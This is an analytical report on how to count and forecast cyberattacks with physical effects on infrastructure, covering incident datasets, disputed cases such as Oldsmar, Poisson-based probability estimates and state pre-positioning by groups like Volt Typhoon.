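Companies that do disclose attacks now reveal less about them. Ginter and colleagues could not tell how the attack had impaired operations in 65% of the 2025 cases. Many companies published little beyond the minimum that US stock market rules require, and some left it unclear whether the affected "operations" were offices or production lines. In earlier years, the researchers attributed about 30% of stoppages to direct interference with OT, 30% to precautionary shutdowns, 30% to dependence on IT systems and 10% to trouble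 at a supplier or customer. They have stopped publishing this breakdown, so forecasters have lost much of the data they need to treat the IT and OT routes separately.

### Would an operator recognise an attack?

Many operators would struggle to tell an attack from a breakdown. *Launched: 9th Annual Dragos OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) reports that Dragos found adequate monitoring of OT networks in only 46% of its assessments, and that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when a strange fault should prompt a cyber investigation. Commands to industrial equipment leave only brief traces on the network, so if nobody was recording at the time, investigators may never be able to reconstruct what happened.

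About 30% of the cases that Dragos investigated began as operational problems that the owner couldn't explain. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026) adds that some anomalies could not be classified at all. A company could therefore record an attack as a fault in its maintenance log and never correct the entry. The 30% figure can't be used as the share of unexplained faults that are attacks, because Dragos only sees the cases that companies ask it to investigate, and most equipment faults are ordinary failures.

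Dragos (2026) reported in a press release that companies with thorough monitoring of their operational technology (OT) took an average of five days to detect and contain ransomware in it, compared with an industry average of 42 days. Dragos sells such monitoring, and its clients are not a random sample of industry. Its figures are good evidence that many operators would struggle to detect intrusions, but they cannot be used to estimate how many attacks were missed.

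Dragos also found that companies often record an attack as "IT only" because the affected computers run Windows, even when those computers control machinery. A resulting stoppage still counts as a physical-effect incident, but the mistake makes the IT route look more common than it is.

### The Illinois water pump, 2011

On 10 November 2011, analysts at an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that someone using an internet address in Russia had broken into a water district's control system and switched it on and off until a pump burned out. The report leaked, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs?* describes the resulting suspicion that foreign saboteurs had successfully attacked critical infrastructure on American soil for the first time.

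ICS-CERT, then the federal emergency team for industrial control systems, heard about the report six days after the state centre issued it. The team found nothing in the first log file to support the claim, so it sent specialists to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more logs. On 23 November, it announced in its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen passwords or unauthorised traffic from Russia. It did not yet know why the pump had failed. A contractor later explained that he had logged in legitimately while on holiday in Russia, months before the breakdown.

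The public correction came within two weeks, but only because the accusation had leaked. ICS-CERT called naming an affected organisation "highly unusual", so both the suspicion and the correction would normally have stayed private. The original story also continued to circulate after the correction. *The other Russian cyberattack that never happened*, published by MuckRock, reports that the Department of Homeland Security presented what appears to be the same alert as a success, which a Senate report criticised in 2012. The MuckRock article itself places the pump in Indiana.

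### Oldsmar, 2021

Reassessing an alleged poisoning attempt in Oldsmar, Florida, took more than two years. On 5 February 2021 an operator at the town's water plant, which serves 15,000 customers, reported that someone had taken over his screen remotely. The setting for lye, a chemical that controls acidity, had jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He changed it back at once. Officials said the extra lye would have taken at least 24 hours to reach customers and that other safeguards would have caught it.

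The county sheriff announced the incident at a press conference three days later, and it became national news. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the head of CISA cited it when asking Congress for money, and that an Environmental Protection Agency official cited it when announcing new rules for water companies. The water industry's information-sharing centre had suggested early on that an employee might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the trailing zeros.

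In March 2023, Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reported that Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, called it a "non-event". He said the FBI had found no sign of outside access and thought that the employee who raised the alarm had probably caused the change himself. The FBI was more guarded in a statement quoted in Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023), saying it was "not able to confirm that this incident was initiated by a targeted cyber intrusion". The sheriff's office said its case was still open.

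The FBI's statement does not rule out an attack, and Braithwaite's fuller account is second-hand. Still, nobody has published evidence of an intruder, so forecasters should leave Oldsmar out of a base rate or assign a low probability that it was an attack. Even if the original account were correct, the case would be mild, because the operator reversed the change before it affected the water supply.

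Corrections do not reach every account of an incident. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), funded by the US Department of Energy, treats Oldsmar as a confirmed attack and analyses six techniques used by the supposed intruder. The laboratory relied on public reports, finished before the FBI's statement and has not updated the document. A researcher who finds the case in both this report and the news coverage may count them as independent confirmation, although both rely on the same initial announcement.

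### Who gains from a high count?

Activists want attention, so they announce their attacks whether or not they succeed. A screenshot of a pump's control panel proves at most that someone reached the panel, which is class 1. Criminals also exaggerate, because a frightening reputation helps them collect ransoms. Because activists publicize their attacks, the record of their successful attacks is more complete than the record of criminal ones. A factory that quietly pays a ransom may never appear in any list.

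Security companies sell more when the threat seems to be growing. Waterfall Security once advertised its count of 68 attacks in 2023 as "nearly doubling yearly", although the count had risen only 19%, from 57 the year before. But its latest report opens with a fall in attacks and includes the full list of cases, so anyone can check them. Readers can usually trust such a list more than the headline.

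### How can 3,300 victims and 57 attacks both be right?

Dragos reports that ransomware groups hit 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025. Waterfall's list contains 57 attacks with physical effects, of which at most 43 were ransomware, counting every unexplained case as ransomware. That is at most about one publicly known stoppage for every 77 victims in the Dragos count.

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. A manufacturer whose payroll files are stolen can be a ransomware victim without losing any production, but such a case does not meet Waterfall's conditions. Dragos also counts organisations, while Waterfall counts attacks, and one attack can hit several organisations.

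The ratio therefore doesn't measure the chance that ransomware stops a factory. If 10% of the 3,300 victims had lost some production, there would have been about 330 stoppages, nearly six times Waterfall's total. Dragos saw significant disruption in every OT ransomware case it responded to in 2025, but companies tend to call OT specialists when their plant is already in trouble. The true share is probably well above one in 77 and well below 100%, and neither dataset can narrow that range much.

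The German government's series follows a different rule, under which operators of critical infrastructure must notify the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) of attacks that could affect their services, even if those services aren't interrupted. Such a rule would include the December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites, which Waterfall left out. The security company NCC Group uses a looser test and counts the victims that ransomware gangs name publicly.

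| Compiler | What it counts | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Dragos | Ransomware against industrial organisations | Attacks up 64% in 2025 |
| NCC Group | Victims that ransomware gangs name | Roughly flat in 2025 |
| BSI | Attacks that could affect German critical infrastructure | Reports up 6% in the year to mid-2025 |
| Ginter and colleagues | Publicly known attacks with physical effects worldwide | Attacks down 25% in 2025 |

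These series could separately support a report of a boom, a plateau or a decline, but they can be reconciled. The gangs' shift from locking computers to stealing files would let the number of victims rise while stoppages fall. Dragos may also have become better at finding victims. For forecasting physical effects, the Waterfall series is the closest measure, and the others mainly help to explain changes in it.

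### Did anything change between 2022 and 2025?

Dale Peterson, an industrial security consultant, concludes that the number of publicly revealed incidents with physical effects stayed very small and largely unchanged over these four years. He considers percentages useless for numbers this small, and objects to the headline that attacks by states and activists "doubled" in 2025, when they rose from seven to 14. State attacks fell from six to three, while activist attacks rose from one to 11.

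A rough check supports him on the totals. If attacks arrived independently at a steady average of about 65 a year, chance alone would typically move the annual figure by about eight, so totals of 57, 68, 76 and 57 are not unusual. The doubling is also weak evidence, because if the underlying rate had been the same in both years, 14 or more of the 21 attacks would still have fallen in 2025 about one time in ten.

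The rise in activist attacks is harder to attribute to chance. If the rate had not changed, the probability of at least 11 of the 12 attacks falling in the second year would be about 1 in 300. That calculation assumes that the attacks were unrelated and that the researchers could reliably tell activists from states, and both assumptions are doubtful. Activist attacks probably did become more common, but the record doesn't justify extrapolating an elevenfold annual increase.

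Peterson's conclusion also applies only to incidents that became public. If companies have become less willing to disclose attacks, which Ginter acknowledges is possible, the true number could be rising while the public count stays flat.

### Correcting for late reports

The record always undercounts attacks from recent months because some are not yet publicly known. For example, the cargo ship *Meghna Princess* ran onto rocks near a Russian port in 2024 after someone falsified its satellite positioning signals, but the cause became public only in 2025.

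Forecasters can correct for this if they record both when each attack happened and when it became public. They can work out from older cases what share of attacks usually becomes public within three months, six months and so on. Dividing a recent count by the matching share gives an estimate of the eventual total. The table uses invented numbers for a count made at the end of December.

| Quarter of attack | Known so far | Share usually known by now | Estimated eventual total |
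|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| April–June | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| July–September | 12 | 60% | 20 |
| October–December | 6 | 30% | 20 |

The corrected figures show attacks holding flat during the year, although the raw counts fall by two-thirds. The estimate for the final quarter is fragile, because one more report would raise it from 20 to more than 23. The method also fails if companies start disclosing faster or slower than before, and it cannot account for attacks that never become public.

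Late reports are unlikely to explain the whole drop from 76 attacks to 57. If Waterfall stops collecting cases at about the same point each year, late reporting lowers each year's first total by a similar proportion, and would create a false drop only if the delays had grown longer.

### Estimating missed attacks from two lists

Researchers can estimate how many cases are missing from two independent lists by counting the cases that appear on both. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. The estimated total is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of cases on both.

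Suppose two research groups each list 40 attacks, and 20 attacks are on both lists (these numbers are invented). The second group found half of the first group's cases. If it also found half of all attacks, the total is 40 × 40 / 20 = 80. Together the groups found 60 different attacks, so about 20 are missing from both lists.

This works only if being on one list makes an attack no more likely to be on the other. But both groups read the same news reports and company filings, so they tend to find the same prominent attacks and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose there were 280 attacks, 40 prominent and 240 obscure, and each group had a 70% chance of finding each prominent attack and a 5% chance of finding each obscure one. Each list would again contain about 40 attacks, with about 20 on both. The formula would still give 80, less than a third of the true number.

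Other problems push the estimate up. If one group reads mainly English sources and the other mainly Russian ones, their lists will share few cases even if neither group misses much in its own language. The overlap also shrinks if researchers fail to notice that two entries with different names describe the same attack. A false alarm on one list adds to the estimate too, while one that appears on both looks like a well-confirmed case.

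The Dragos and Waterfall figures cannot be used in the formula, which requires two lists covering the same kind of event in the same places and period. Waterfall and ICS STRIVE compile their count together, so they provide only one list. Even with suitable lists, shared sources are usually the largest problem, so the result is probably a minimum. It also leaves out operations too secret for either group to have found.

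### How could a reporting law change the numbers?

A US law passed in March 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will require many companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements start when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and Mascellino reported on 10 November that the review was still pending.

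*US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports one security executive's estimate that the DHS cyber incident reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. The final number could differ, since many commenters asked for a narrower scope. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the revised text is not public.

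As a hypothetical example, suppose that 200 attacks a year meet the reporting threshold and that the law raises the share victims report from 20% to 70%. Official reports would rise from 40 to 140, an increase of 250%, with no change in the number of attacks. If the rule took effect just as attackers adopted better AI tools, analysts could easily attribute the whole increase to the tools.

Double counting could add to the rise. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) notes that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. Adding the agencies' totals would count that incident more than once. CISA hopes that a more detailed reporting form, introduced in November 2026, will help it link related incidents, which could reduce the number of apparently separate attacks.

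The law exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, so public lists might hardly change, and official totals could jump while Waterfall's count stayed flat. Forecasters can limit the confusion by following a series whose rules have not changed and by giving extra weight to class 3 and 4 events, which would mostly have become public anyway. They should also avoid questions such as "Will CISA receive more incident reports in 2027 than in 2026?", because the answer may depend mainly on when the rule takes effect.

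## How do a few incidents become an annual probability?

A forecaster turns a list of incidents into an annual probability by estimating how often such events happen, then calculating the chance of at least one in a given year. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which events to count, which years to include, and how closely next year will resemble those years.

### The Poisson model

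The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events in a year, provided that the events are independent of one another and their average rate is steady. The chance of exactly k events is

P(k) = exp(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here λ (lambda) is the average number of events per year, and exp(−λ) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λ. The symbol k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and 0! equals 1. For k = 0 the formula shrinks to exp(−λ), which is the chance of a year with no events. The chance of at least one is everything else:

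P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−λ)

Three events in 17 years give a rate of λ = 3/17, or about 0.18 a year, and a 16% probability of at least one event in a given year. The probability is slightly lower than the rate because some years would have two or more events. The two numbers almost match at low rates, but a rate of 1 a year gives 63% and a rate of 3 gives 95%. Forecasters should therefore adjust λ rather than the probability when they account for AI, better defences or unreported cases, since doubling a 63% probability would put it above 100%.

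### When the rate itself is uncertain

Three events are too few to estimate the annual rate λ precisely. A true rate of 0.1 a year would produce three or more events in 17 years about a quarter of the time, and a true rate of 0.35 would produce three or fewer about one time in six.

The gamma-Poisson model deals with this by treating λ as unknown. A gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers, describes how plausible each value of λ is. Two numbers set its shape. The first, a, works like a count of events already seen, and the second, b, works like the years spent watching for them. After k events in T years, the forecaster adds k to a and T to b. That is the whole update. Averaging the Poisson result over all the plausible values of λ then gives the chance of at least one event in the next t years:

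P = 1 − ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a + k)

The forecaster still has to choose a and b before looking at the data. A common choice for someone with no other information is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which sets a = 0.5 and b = 0. It amounts to half an event seen in no time at all. Its technical merit is that the answer comes out the same whether the forecaster works in events per year or in average years between events. For a one-year forecast, the formula becomes

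P = 1 − (T / (T + 1))^(k + 0.5)

### Blackouts from attackers operating grid controls

In three confirmed cases, attackers have caused a blackout by operating grid controls. All three were in Ukraine, in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022. Counting from 2010 through 2026 gives T = 17 years and k = 3 blackouts. The chance of at least one more next year is 1 − (17/18)^3.5, or about 18%. Over five years, it is 1 − (17/22)^3.5, or about 59%.

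The 18% is the right figure for a bet, but it averages over a wide range of possible values of λ. With these inputs, λ has a 90% chance of lying between 0.06 and 0.41 a year, which corresponds to an annual probability between 6% and 34%.

Including one disputed case, the Caracas blackout of 3 January 2026, noticeably changes the estimated annual probability. Unnamed American officials attributed the blackout to a cyberattack, but no public evidence settles the question. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of serious physical damage to at least three substations. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the blackout relied on jamming, graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines, and possibly cyber effects.

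With Caracas as a fourth event, the chance is 1 − (17/18)^4.5, or about 23%. A forecaster who gives even odds that hackers operated the controls can average the two results to get about 20%. A blackout that follows both bombing and hacking is harder to classify, because the hacking may have added nothing. Forecasters should write a rule for such cases before counting. Power cuts during a conflict can also have ordinary causes. When parts of Israel lost power for about 20 minutes on 26 November 2026, the national electricity company blamed a short circuit, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026). That outage is therefore left out of the count.

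### How much does the reference class matter?

Ukraine has been fighting Russia or Russian-backed forces since 2014, so all three blackouts happened in a country at war. For countries outside armed conflict, k = 0, and the formula gives 1 − (17/18)^0.5, or about 3%.

That 3% comes entirely from the prior, since there are no events. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible and sets a = 1, gives almost 6%. With three events, the choice of prior hardly matters, as the Jeffreys prior gives 18% and the flat one gives 20%.

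The rule of three is a useful check when the count is zero. If there have been no incidents in T years, the annual rate is probably below 3/T, because a rate that high would produce T years without an incident only about 5% of the time. For 17 years, the upper bound is 0.18 incidents a year, which people usually read as an 18% annual probability, although the exact conversion is 16%. The data therefore cannot rule out an annual probability six times the estimate.

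The 3% also covers all countries outside armed conflict combined. A single country, such as Norway, should get a small share of it, or a larger share if it is in a dispute with a capable state. The United States is not currently in this group because it has been in a conflict with Iran since February 2026.

Slightly changing the definition of the event can affect the estimated probability more than any choice of prior. *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026) reports that government officials have confirmed the four-day shutdown of a small British power plant in July 2026. No customer is known to have lost power, so it wasn't a blackout, but it counts as a cyberattack that stopped the generation or delivery of electricity, as does the 2025 attack on the small hydroelectric plant at Tczew in Poland.

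| Reference class, 2010–2026 | Events | Chance of at least one next year |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts from attackers operating grid controls, worldwide | 3 | 18% |
| The same, counting Caracas | 4 | 23% |
| The same, without Caracas, if at least 10,000 people demonstrably lost power | 2 | 13% |
| Any cyberattack that stopped generation or delivery, worldwide, without Caracas | At least 5 | 27% |
| Blackouts from attackers operating grid controls, outside armed conflict | 0 | 3% |
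| Any cyberattack that stopped generation or delivery, outside armed conflict | At least 2 | 13% |

All six rows use the same formula and the same 17 years. The estimates in the rows that include stopped plants are probably too low, because a brief stoppage at a small generator in 2013 might never have become public. Whether Britain and Poland were "outside armed conflict" is also debatable. Neither was fighting on its own territory, but Britain had let American forces use its bases against Iran, and Poland is one of Ukraine's main supporters.

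### Which year should the count start from?

The starting year matters nearly as much as the definition. If we use the three Ukrainian blackouts, counting from 2000 gives a 12% chance of another such event next year, while counting from 2015 gives 24%. Counting from 2017 leaves only one event in ten years and gives 13%.

Starting in 2015 is the least defensible of these choices, because the first blackout happened that year. A window that opens with an event will nearly always overstate the rate. The start year should be chosen for a reason unrelated to the events being counted. 2010 is a reasonable choice because, after Stuxnet was discovered that year, governments knew that software could wreck machinery and investigators knew to look for it. Starting in 2000 would add ten years in which few states had tried to build such weapons and few utilities could have recognised one.

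For all attacks with physical effects, an annual rate averaged from 2010 would be misleading because it would include years before ransomware gangs began targeting industry. Ginter and colleagues found that this was the main reason for a step increase in attacks between 2019 and 2021. They also warn that highly automated attacks could cause a similar increase, which would make the totals since 2022 equally out of date.

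The opposite mistake is to measure growth partway through a sudden rise and assume it will continue. In 2023, Reed relayed a warning that attacks might shut down up to 15,000 industrial sites within five years. That projection was based on a single year in which attacks had grown 2.4 times. The annual number of attacks has since gone from 57 to 76 and back to 57.

### Do the annual totals vary more than chance allows?

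The totals for 2022 to 2025 were 57, 68, 76 and 57, with a mean of 64.5. The variance measures how far the totals scatter around that mean. The four differences from the mean are −7.5, 3.5, 11.5 and −7.5. Their squares add up to 257, and dividing by three (one less than the number of years) gives a variance of about 86.

In a Poisson process, the variance equals the mean. Data with a larger variance are overdispersed, which usually means that the rate changes from year to year or that one event makes another more likely. The variance-to-mean ratio here, 86 to 64.5 or 1.33, may indicate overdispersion, but a Poisson process with a constant rate and the same mean would produce a ratio at least that high about one time in four.

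Four years of data are too few to show whether the rate is steady. To reject a steady rate at the usual 5% level, the observed variance would have to exceed roughly 168. Even if the true variance were twice the mean, the observed variance over four years would exceed that threshold only about a quarter of the time. The same data are compatible with a true variance anywhere from less than half the mean to about 18 times the mean.

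Forecasters have good reasons to expect overdispersion, meaning that incident counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. A police operation against one gang can lower the rate of attacks for months, and a newly discovered weakness in a popular product can raise it. The negative binomial distribution adds a second parameter for this extra variation. The gamma-Poisson model produces the same distribution when the rate, λ, is uncertain.

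The choice of model affects how surprising the next total should be. If the rate is steady, the 95% range for a year is about 47 to 82 attacks, allowing for uncertainty about the rate. If the variance is twice the mean, the range widens to about 40 to 89.

If the 43 criminal and unexplained cases of 2025 grew by the 30% to 60% that Ginter and colleagues expect for ransomware, and the other 14 attacks stayed unchanged, the 2026 total would be 70 to 83. Nearly all of those values also fall inside the range for an unchanged rate, so a total of 75, for example, would be poor evidence for either growth or no change.

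### One campaign, a hundred sites

The independence assumption fails badly for attacks on different sites. In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 exposed systems in the American water sector, and TechRadar relays a report that a single actor was most likely responsible. Whatever made an attack on one system likely, such as a decision in Tehran or a contractor's habit of leaving controllers exposed to the internet, also made attacks on the others likely.

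Suppose such a campaign occurs every two years on average and always hits 100 sites, for a long-run average of 50 sites a year. A Poisson model that treats the sites as independent events would predict between about 36 and 64 sites in nearly every year, and practically no chance of a year with none. But 61% of years would have none, and most of the others would have 100.

The remedy is to model the two quantities separately. The number of campaigns in a year, N, follows a Poisson or negative binomial distribution with mean λ. Each campaign then hits some number of sites, drawn from a distribution of its own with mean m and standard deviation s. If N is Poisson, the total number of sites has

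mean = λ × m

variance = λ × (m² + s²)

In the example, λ = 0.5, m = 100 and s = 0. The variance is 5,000, a hundred times the mean.

Real campaigns vary widely in size. The 76 attacks in 2024 affected 1,015 sites, an average of 13 each, but the three largest incidents that Peterson identified account for 956 of those sites, or 94%. The other 73 attacks account for only 59 sites, fewer than one each, so the compilers evidently had no site count for some of them. These figures are hard to reconcile with the statement, in a summary on the Austrian website LSZ, that most attacks cause physical consequences at several locations.

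A national forecaster mostly needs the campaign rate, because one campaign is enough to make the news and trigger a government response. The manager of a single waterworks needs to multiply that rate by the chance that a campaign reaches that waterworks. If there is one campaign every two years, again an invented rate, and each campaign targets about one in 1,500 of the country's 152,000 public water systems, the annual risk to a single system is about one in 3,000.

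That average combines utilities with very different risks. If, say, only 3,000 of the systems had a controller that anyone could reach from the internet, the risk for those would be about one in 60 a year, and for the rest it would be close to zero. The manager can find out which group the waterworks is in, which is more useful than refining the national rate.

Surveys suggest a much higher figure for industry in general. Ginter and colleagues cite one by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which about ten of 330 respondents, or 3%, had an outage or a degraded engineering system after a security incident in the previous year. That figure includes mistakes by employees and faults too small to stop production, and respondents to a security survey don't represent a random sample of plants. A rate per organisation also can't be compared with a worldwide count until both cover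 the same kind of event.

### When the number of targets changes

Using a steady annual rate means assuming a steady supply of targets. Ginter and colleagues think the supply is growing because companies keep automating more equipment and connecting it to the internet and to cloud services. CISA is trying to shrink it by urging owners to take controllers off the internet.

Forecasters can account for changes in the number of exposed devices by measuring exposure in device-years instead of years. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers caused three independent physical effects over five years in which 40,000 controllers were exposed, or 200,000 device-years. If 40,000 remain exposed next year, the chance of at least one more effect that year is 1 − (200/240)^3.5, or 47%. If the number doubles to 80,000, the chance is 1 − (200/280)^3.5, or 69%.

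This works for attackers who scan the internet and attack whatever they find, but less well for a group that has already decided to attack. Halving the number of exposed controllers may halve the number of sites such a group can reach, but the group may still run its campaign against the rest. Exposure therefore belongs mainly in the estimate of sites per campaign, and only partly in the estimate of the number of campaigns.

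### Separate rates for war and peace

Attacks by states and activists come in bursts that follow international conflicts. Ginter and colleagues found that in 2025 Russia was among the three countries with the most recorded attacks for the first time, mainly because of Ukrainian operations. In July 2026, five months into the conflict between the US and Iran, an attack hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind it but had not reached a definite conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

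A single average rate is too high for a country at peace and too low for one at war. It is better to estimate a rate for each condition and weight the results by the chance of war. If q is the probability that the country will be at war next year, then

P = q × (1 − exp(−λ_war)) + (1 − q) × (1 − exp(−λ_peace))

As an invented example, suppose that the chance of war in a given year, q, is 10%, and that attackers would cause an average of two physical effects a year in wartime and one a century in peacetime. The chance of at least one physical effect in the year is then (0.10 × 0.865) + (0.90 × 0.010), or about 9.5%. Wartime attacks account for nine-tenths of that risk. If q rises to 30%, the total rises to 27%, even though nothing about hackers, controllers or defences has changed.

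The forecaster should average the probabilities, not the rates. Averaging the rates first gives 0.21 events a year and a probability of 19%, twice the correct answer, because it spreads several attacks in one bad year over years that would have had none.

The wartime rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Ukraine had three blackouts of this kind in the 13 years from 2014 to 2026, which gives an annual probability of about 23%. But forecasters know to look at Ukraine only because the blackouts happened there, and many other wars in the same period had none on record. Ukraine's history also doesn't fit a simple war-and-peace model well, because two of its three blackouts came before the full-scale invasion of 2022. Russia later began firing missiles at power stations, which was a quicker way to cut off the electricity.

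### How far can mild attacks predict severe ones?

No confirmed sabotage has reached class 4 (a loss of service lasting more than three days, or deaths). Applied directly, the Jeffreys formula gives an annual probability of 3%, as it does for any other class with no events in 17 years. If the forecast covers criminals as well as saboteurs, and the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown counts as class 4, the probability is about 8%.

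Forecasters may try to improve the estimate by fitting a curve to the sizes of past events, including the more numerous mild ones, and extending it to larger events. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) found that the chance of a data breach exposing at least V people's records fell in proportion to 1/V^0.7, so a breach ten times as large was only about five times as rare. Such distributions are called heavy-tailed, because extreme events remain likely enough to dominate the total. When the exponent is below 1, the average event size never stabilizes, because sooner or later a new record event outweighs everything before it.

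Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, fitted a log-normal distribution to the sizes of American data breaches, which means the logarithms of the sizes form a bell curve. This distribution also has a long tail, but very large breaches eventually become much rarer than Maillart and Sornette's formula implies. Two curves can agree closely on ordinary breaches and still give very different probabilities for a breach larger than any on record.

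The costs of industrial attacks look heavy-tailed too. Ginter and colleagues rank the 2025 attack that closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories, at $2.5 billion, among the three most consequential in the history of OT. They compare it with Stuxnet, at $2–3 billion, and the $1.4 billion that the drug maker Merck recovered from insurers after NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Most other attacks on their 2025 list cost a tiny fraction of the $2.5 billion.

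Extending any of these curves to class 4 is unreliable, partly because few cases have published durations. The class 3 sabotage cases include only three for losses of service: about one hour, up to six hours and almost two days. Suppose the chance of a loss lasting at least h hours is 1/h^c. About 12% of losses would then last beyond 72 hours if c = 0.5, but only 1.4% if c = 1. The three durations fit both values fairly well, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of eight even if the curve has the right shape.

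The shape is questionable because class 4 attacks differ from class 3 attacks in more than duration. Engineers ended the Ukrainian blackouts by closing breakers that still worked. For a loss to last a week, attackers would probably have to destroy equipment that takes weeks to replace, prevent manual operation, or strike during a cold spell or a bombardment. The Sandworm group apparently tried to cause lasting damage in Kyiv in 2016 and failed. The short blackouts don't show how often such an attempt would succeed.

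Data breaches are also an imperfect guide because a thief can copy a hundred million records almost as easily as a million, whereas pumps, breakers and turbines differ from site to site and have staff nearby. These physical limits may shorten the tail of the severity distribution, though shared suppliers and identical equipment could lengthen it. A sounder method is to break a class 4 event into the conditions it requires, estimate the probability of each, and publish a range that spans at least a factor of ten.

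### States do not attack at random

Critics of this approach can fairly object that states choose when to attack, so attacks do not occur at random. States weigh the risk of retaliation, save their best access for a crisis, and look for the weakest defences. A government that has held back for 17 years may have been deterred the whole time, and that could change within hours. It could then use access prepared over many years to hit dozens of targets on the same day. On this view, the years without attacks are evidence about past political decisions but a poor guide to the next one.

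The Poisson model describes the forecaster's ignorance, so it can be used even though attackers don't act at random. Many separate decisions can look random in total to someone who doesn't know the reasons for each. Governments start wars deliberately, for example, yet the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson showed in *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (1944) that the number of wars beginning each year over more than four centuries closely fitted a Poisson distribution.

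The critics are partly right, however, because Richardson's result depends on there being many decision-makers, and investigators attribute all three Ukrainian blackouts to Sandworm, a single Russian military unit. The worldwide rate of 18% is therefore largely an estimate of what one organisation will do in one war. That figure would lose most of its basis if Russia and Ukraine agreed a lasting peace, and it might be much too low if Russia went to war with another country with a modern grid.

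A base rate is therefore a starting point, which the forecaster adjusts for what is known about the actors. Suppose the base rate is 3% for countries outside armed conflict, and the forecaster learns of a threat that is three times as common in years with a blackout as in years without one (an invented ratio). The odds rise from 3:97 to 9:97, or a probability of about 8%. If the threat were ten times as common, the probability would be 24%. Forecasters who reject the base rate because adversaries are strategic still need a starting point, and they usually use the most vivid recent attack.

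## Why have capable attackers so seldom disrupted infrastructure?

Hackers working for governments have broken into many more power, water and pipeline companies than they have disrupted. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates suspected Chinese targeting of American infrastructure to 2013 and consistent Russian targeting to at least 2016. There is no public evidence that either government has cut off an essential service in the United States. Forecasters need to know why, because attackers held back only by fear of retaliation could change their minds in a day, without the years it would take to develop missing skills.

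### Access without disruption

US authorities link the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese government, which denies any involvement. The group practises pre-positioning, keeping access to its victims' networks for possible later disruption. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) reports that the group had been inside a Massachusetts electricity and water utility for about nine months when the utility noticed the intrusion in November 2023.

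The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that US authorities believe Volt Typhoon wants to be able to slow an American military mobilisation. Investigators have found traces of the group in Guam and near other US bases. Nobody knows how many victims there are, and Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos, told reporters there are compromised sites "we will never find".

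Dragos reported that in 2025 a group it calls VOLTZITE, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon, took alarm and configuration data from engineering computers and studied which conditions would make a process shut down. Another group, KAMACITE, which helped prepare the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016, probed industrial devices in the United States from March to July. It seemed to be mapping whole control loops, from operators' screens to the equipment they control. An attacker with such a map no longer has to guess how the process will respond. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* adds that Dragos found no evidence that KAMACITE's probing led to a break-in.

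US agencies and security firms disclosed the Pipedream toolkit in April 2022, before any known use. Its makers, probably working for a state, built it to interfere with industrial controllers from several manufacturers. They may have been saving it for a crisis, or may not have finished testing it. The discovery shows that someone had invested in the ability to disrupt infrastructure, but not that the toolkit would have worked against a real plant.

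### Fear of retaliation, or waiting for a crisis?

Governments may hold back because they expect retaliation. The head of the US Air Force's cyber forces said in 2025 that destructive Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a conflict would be "total war in my definition", according to the security news site Breached.company. If deterrence is the main restraint, we would expect states to mostly attack countries that cannot retaliate strongly or that are already attacking them. Russia has blacked out parts of Ukraine but not of the United States, and Iran's 2026 campaign against American water systems followed the outbreak of war.

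Poland fits less well, because Russian attackers disabled equipment at more than 30 of its energy sites in December 2025 even though it belongs to NATO. The power stayed on, either because the attackers chose not to cause a blackout or because they tried and failed.

Deterrence also weakens if the victim will not name the attacker. President Trump blamed Minnesota's state government for the July 2026 attacks there. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who thought officials might be reluctant to contradict him by formally accusing Iran.

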